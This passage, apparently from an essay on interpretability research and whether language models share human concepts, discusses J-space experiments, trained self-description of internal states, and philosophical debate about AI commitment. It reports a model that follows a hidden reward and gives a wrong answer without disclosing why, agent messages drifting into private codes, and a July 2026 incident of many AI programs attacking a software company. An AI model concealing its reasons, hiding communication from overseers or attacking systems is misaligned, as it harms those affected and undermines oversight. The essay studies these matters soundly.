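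The patterns outside the J-space had much less influence on what the model could report. Gurnee and colleagues recorded a model's internal state when it was about to discuss a concept, and separated the part in the J-space from the rest. The J-space part typically made up only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and swapped its choice for another before it answered. The new choice was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials when they swapped only the J-space part, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped everything else.

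For questions like the one about the spider, we can follow the steps that led to the model's answer, and they are steps a person might take. This is good evidence against the idea that a model's English hides a wholly foreign process. But the method can't find a xeno-representation, because it detects only patterns that correspond to words. In its basic form, it even misses concepts that the model needs more than one unit of text to express.

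The J-space never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variation in a model's internal state, but the rest need not be alien to us. When Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to continue a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, though no number appeared in its J-space. When they asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared there and the model answered correctly. The model had been using the line length without representing it in the J-space, much as a typist uses the positions of the keys without thinking about them.

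People also use language in ways they can't explain. Most English speakers say "a big red bus" and not "a red big bus" without being able to state a rule. Gurnee and colleagues found something comparable when they gave a model a Spanish passage and replaced the model's internal pattern for Spanish with the one for French. The model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

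The J-space also offers evidence about what lies behind the Assistant. After post-training, the Assistant's reactions, such as empathy or concern about safety, appeared there while the model was still reading the user's message. So the character already affects how the model reads a message, but this doesn't rule out an actor behind the character, since a well-prepared actor would also listen in character.

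Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether any of this involves experience. Anthropic was studying its own models, but outsiders gave the work some scrutiny before it was published. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say the report changed partly in response to their questions.

### Turning internal states into sentences

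A single word describes a model's internal state only crudely. To get full descriptions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained two copies of a model together. The first copy receives an internal state of the original model and describes it in English. The second tries to reconstruct the state from that description alone. The closer the reconstruction, the more of the state the description must have preserved.

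This is another round trip, and the two copies could develop a private code. "Rabbit" could mean anything, as long as both copies used it the same way. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points, and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

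After training, the reconstructions captured between 60 and 80 per cent of the variation in the model's states. Some of the remaining 20 to 40 per cent may be noise, and some may be familiar information that the descriptions left out, so the gap doesn't show that the rest has no human meaning. The percentage captured also doesn't measure how much of what matters is familiar, because a small part of the variation can have a very large effect, as the work on the J-space shows.

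The descriptions are also often wrong in detail. For a text about Korean historical records, one description mentioned a chronicle that wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general themes were more reliable than the specifics. The method also favours familiar ideas, because the two copies first learned from ordinary English summaries and the training discouraged them from moving far from readable text. If a model used a distinction that no human had a concept of, the first copy would probably still describe it in ordinary words, and might do so badly.

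Despite these faults, editing a description can change what the model does. In one test, hidden instructions told the model that even numbers earned a reward, and a user then asked for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the model's state at the end of the instructions. They used the second copy of the model to work out how this edit would change the state, and made that change in the original model. It then gave odd numbers much more often than it did after a random change of the same kind.

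Here the model had an unstated reason, or something that worked like one, which the researchers could express in English and alter. Someone who didn't know about the reward could understand the reply "42", but not why the model gave it.

### Who does the understanding

Some philosophers think that no discovery about a model's internal states could make it a full partner in conversation. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that people and language models take part in a new kind of language game, Wittgenstein's term for an activity in which words have their use. In this game, one side does all the work of judging and answering for what is said. His account has three conditions:

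1. Only the person who receives a model's output enforces standards of correctness.
2. Only humans are accountable for what follows from it.
3. The output counts as a reason, a piece of evidence or a promise only if humans treat it as one.

Fenoglio relies here on the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something means taking on a commitment that others may challenge. Suppose a solicitor tells a tenant that she has to give one month's notice when the correct period is two, and she loses a month's rent. She can demand an explanation, complain to his professional body and stop trusting him. If a language model gives her the same advice, it can apologise, but it has no reputation or licence to lose. She has to complain to the company that runs it.

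Fenoglio thinks that a model's capability makes no difference to whether it can make a commitment. In one experiment on whether models can report their own internal states, Gurnee and colleagues told a model that someone might have planted a thought in it, and activated the pattern for a word such as "lightning" while it read the question. The model named the planted concept in most trials. Fenoglio says that such results show only that a state caused a report. In his view, making a commitment requires a position among others who can challenge and penalise what one says, just as sending off a football player requires being the referee, however well a spectator knows the rules. He holds that no behaviour can prove that one has such a position.

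This seems right about responsibility, but it doesn't show that the human supplies all the understanding, because the spectator understands the offside rule even though she has no authority to apply it. Fenoglio also leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems the position they now lack. If a change in the law could do that without altering anything inside the system, we can't infer anything from its having the position about which concepts it shares with us. The asymmetry he describes limits how far a model and a person can hold each other to account, but it doesn't prevent them from coordinating or us from translating what the model says.

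### What training passes on

A follower of Wittgenstein may say that, besides lacking a legal position, a model has no share in the form of life that gives our words their use, because it has never hunted for a lost key, listened to a wedding speech or forgiven anybody. The best reply is that people have written about all of these things in great detail, and a model trained on that writing learns much of the structure of that life.

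Text records what people say and how others respond. For example, it contains millions of apologies, along with the replies that accepted them, rejected them or made things worse. A model that predicts such exchanges well has to distinguish an apology from an excuse. It would easily identify why one speaker in the Lincos lessons accepts 5/2 but rejects 10/4. In this respect, a language model is almost the reverse of Rocky in *Project Hail Mary*, who shared Grace's physics and task but none of his customs.

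Pierucci and colleagues also expect a large overlap between the distinctions a model makes and the ones we make, because models learn mostly from what humans have produced and post-training then selects behaviour according to human instructions and preferences. They add that the overlap may not be complete, since a network can form intermediate patterns that help it predict text but match nothing in human thought.

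Training can also connect what a model would say about its conduct with what it does. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour in the original situations improved even when nobody interrupted, although they hadn't trained that behaviour directly. Patterns for words such as "honest" also became active in its J-space, and removing them reversed most of the improvement.

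Fenoglio could answer that this is another causal connection and not a commitment. But children also learn to keep promises through causes, such as praise and other people's disappointment. To follow someone's reasons, we need what she would say in defence of an act to be related to why she did it. The experiment suggests that training can at least partly bring this about in a model, but the hidden reward for even numbers shows that we can't assume it.

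Language models can't learn everything about people from text. Training on text gives us no reason to think that a model knows what hunger is like. A model also can't learn reactions that people never mention because everyone has them, unless those reactions affect what people write.

Further training can take away what earlier training gave a language model. Pierucci and colleagues describe an experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which programs first learned to communicate in human language and then received rewards only for succeeding at a shared task. Their messages remained useful to them but drifted away from ordinary language unless the researchers added constraints to prevent it. This drift matters more now that artificial systems exchange large numbers of messages with each other. About 1,200 of OpenAI's programs exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files around the time many of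 them attacked the software company Hugging Face in July 2026. There is no sign that those messages had drifted, but the quantity alone made it hard for investigators to reconstruct what had happened.

If two programs that run a warehouse trained together long enough, they might come to use "the blue van is late" to mean that the north door is free. An English speaker reading this message would know every word but get the meaning wrong. She could discover her mistake by watching what the program that received it did next, as Quine's linguist would have done, but only if she realized the sentence needed translating.
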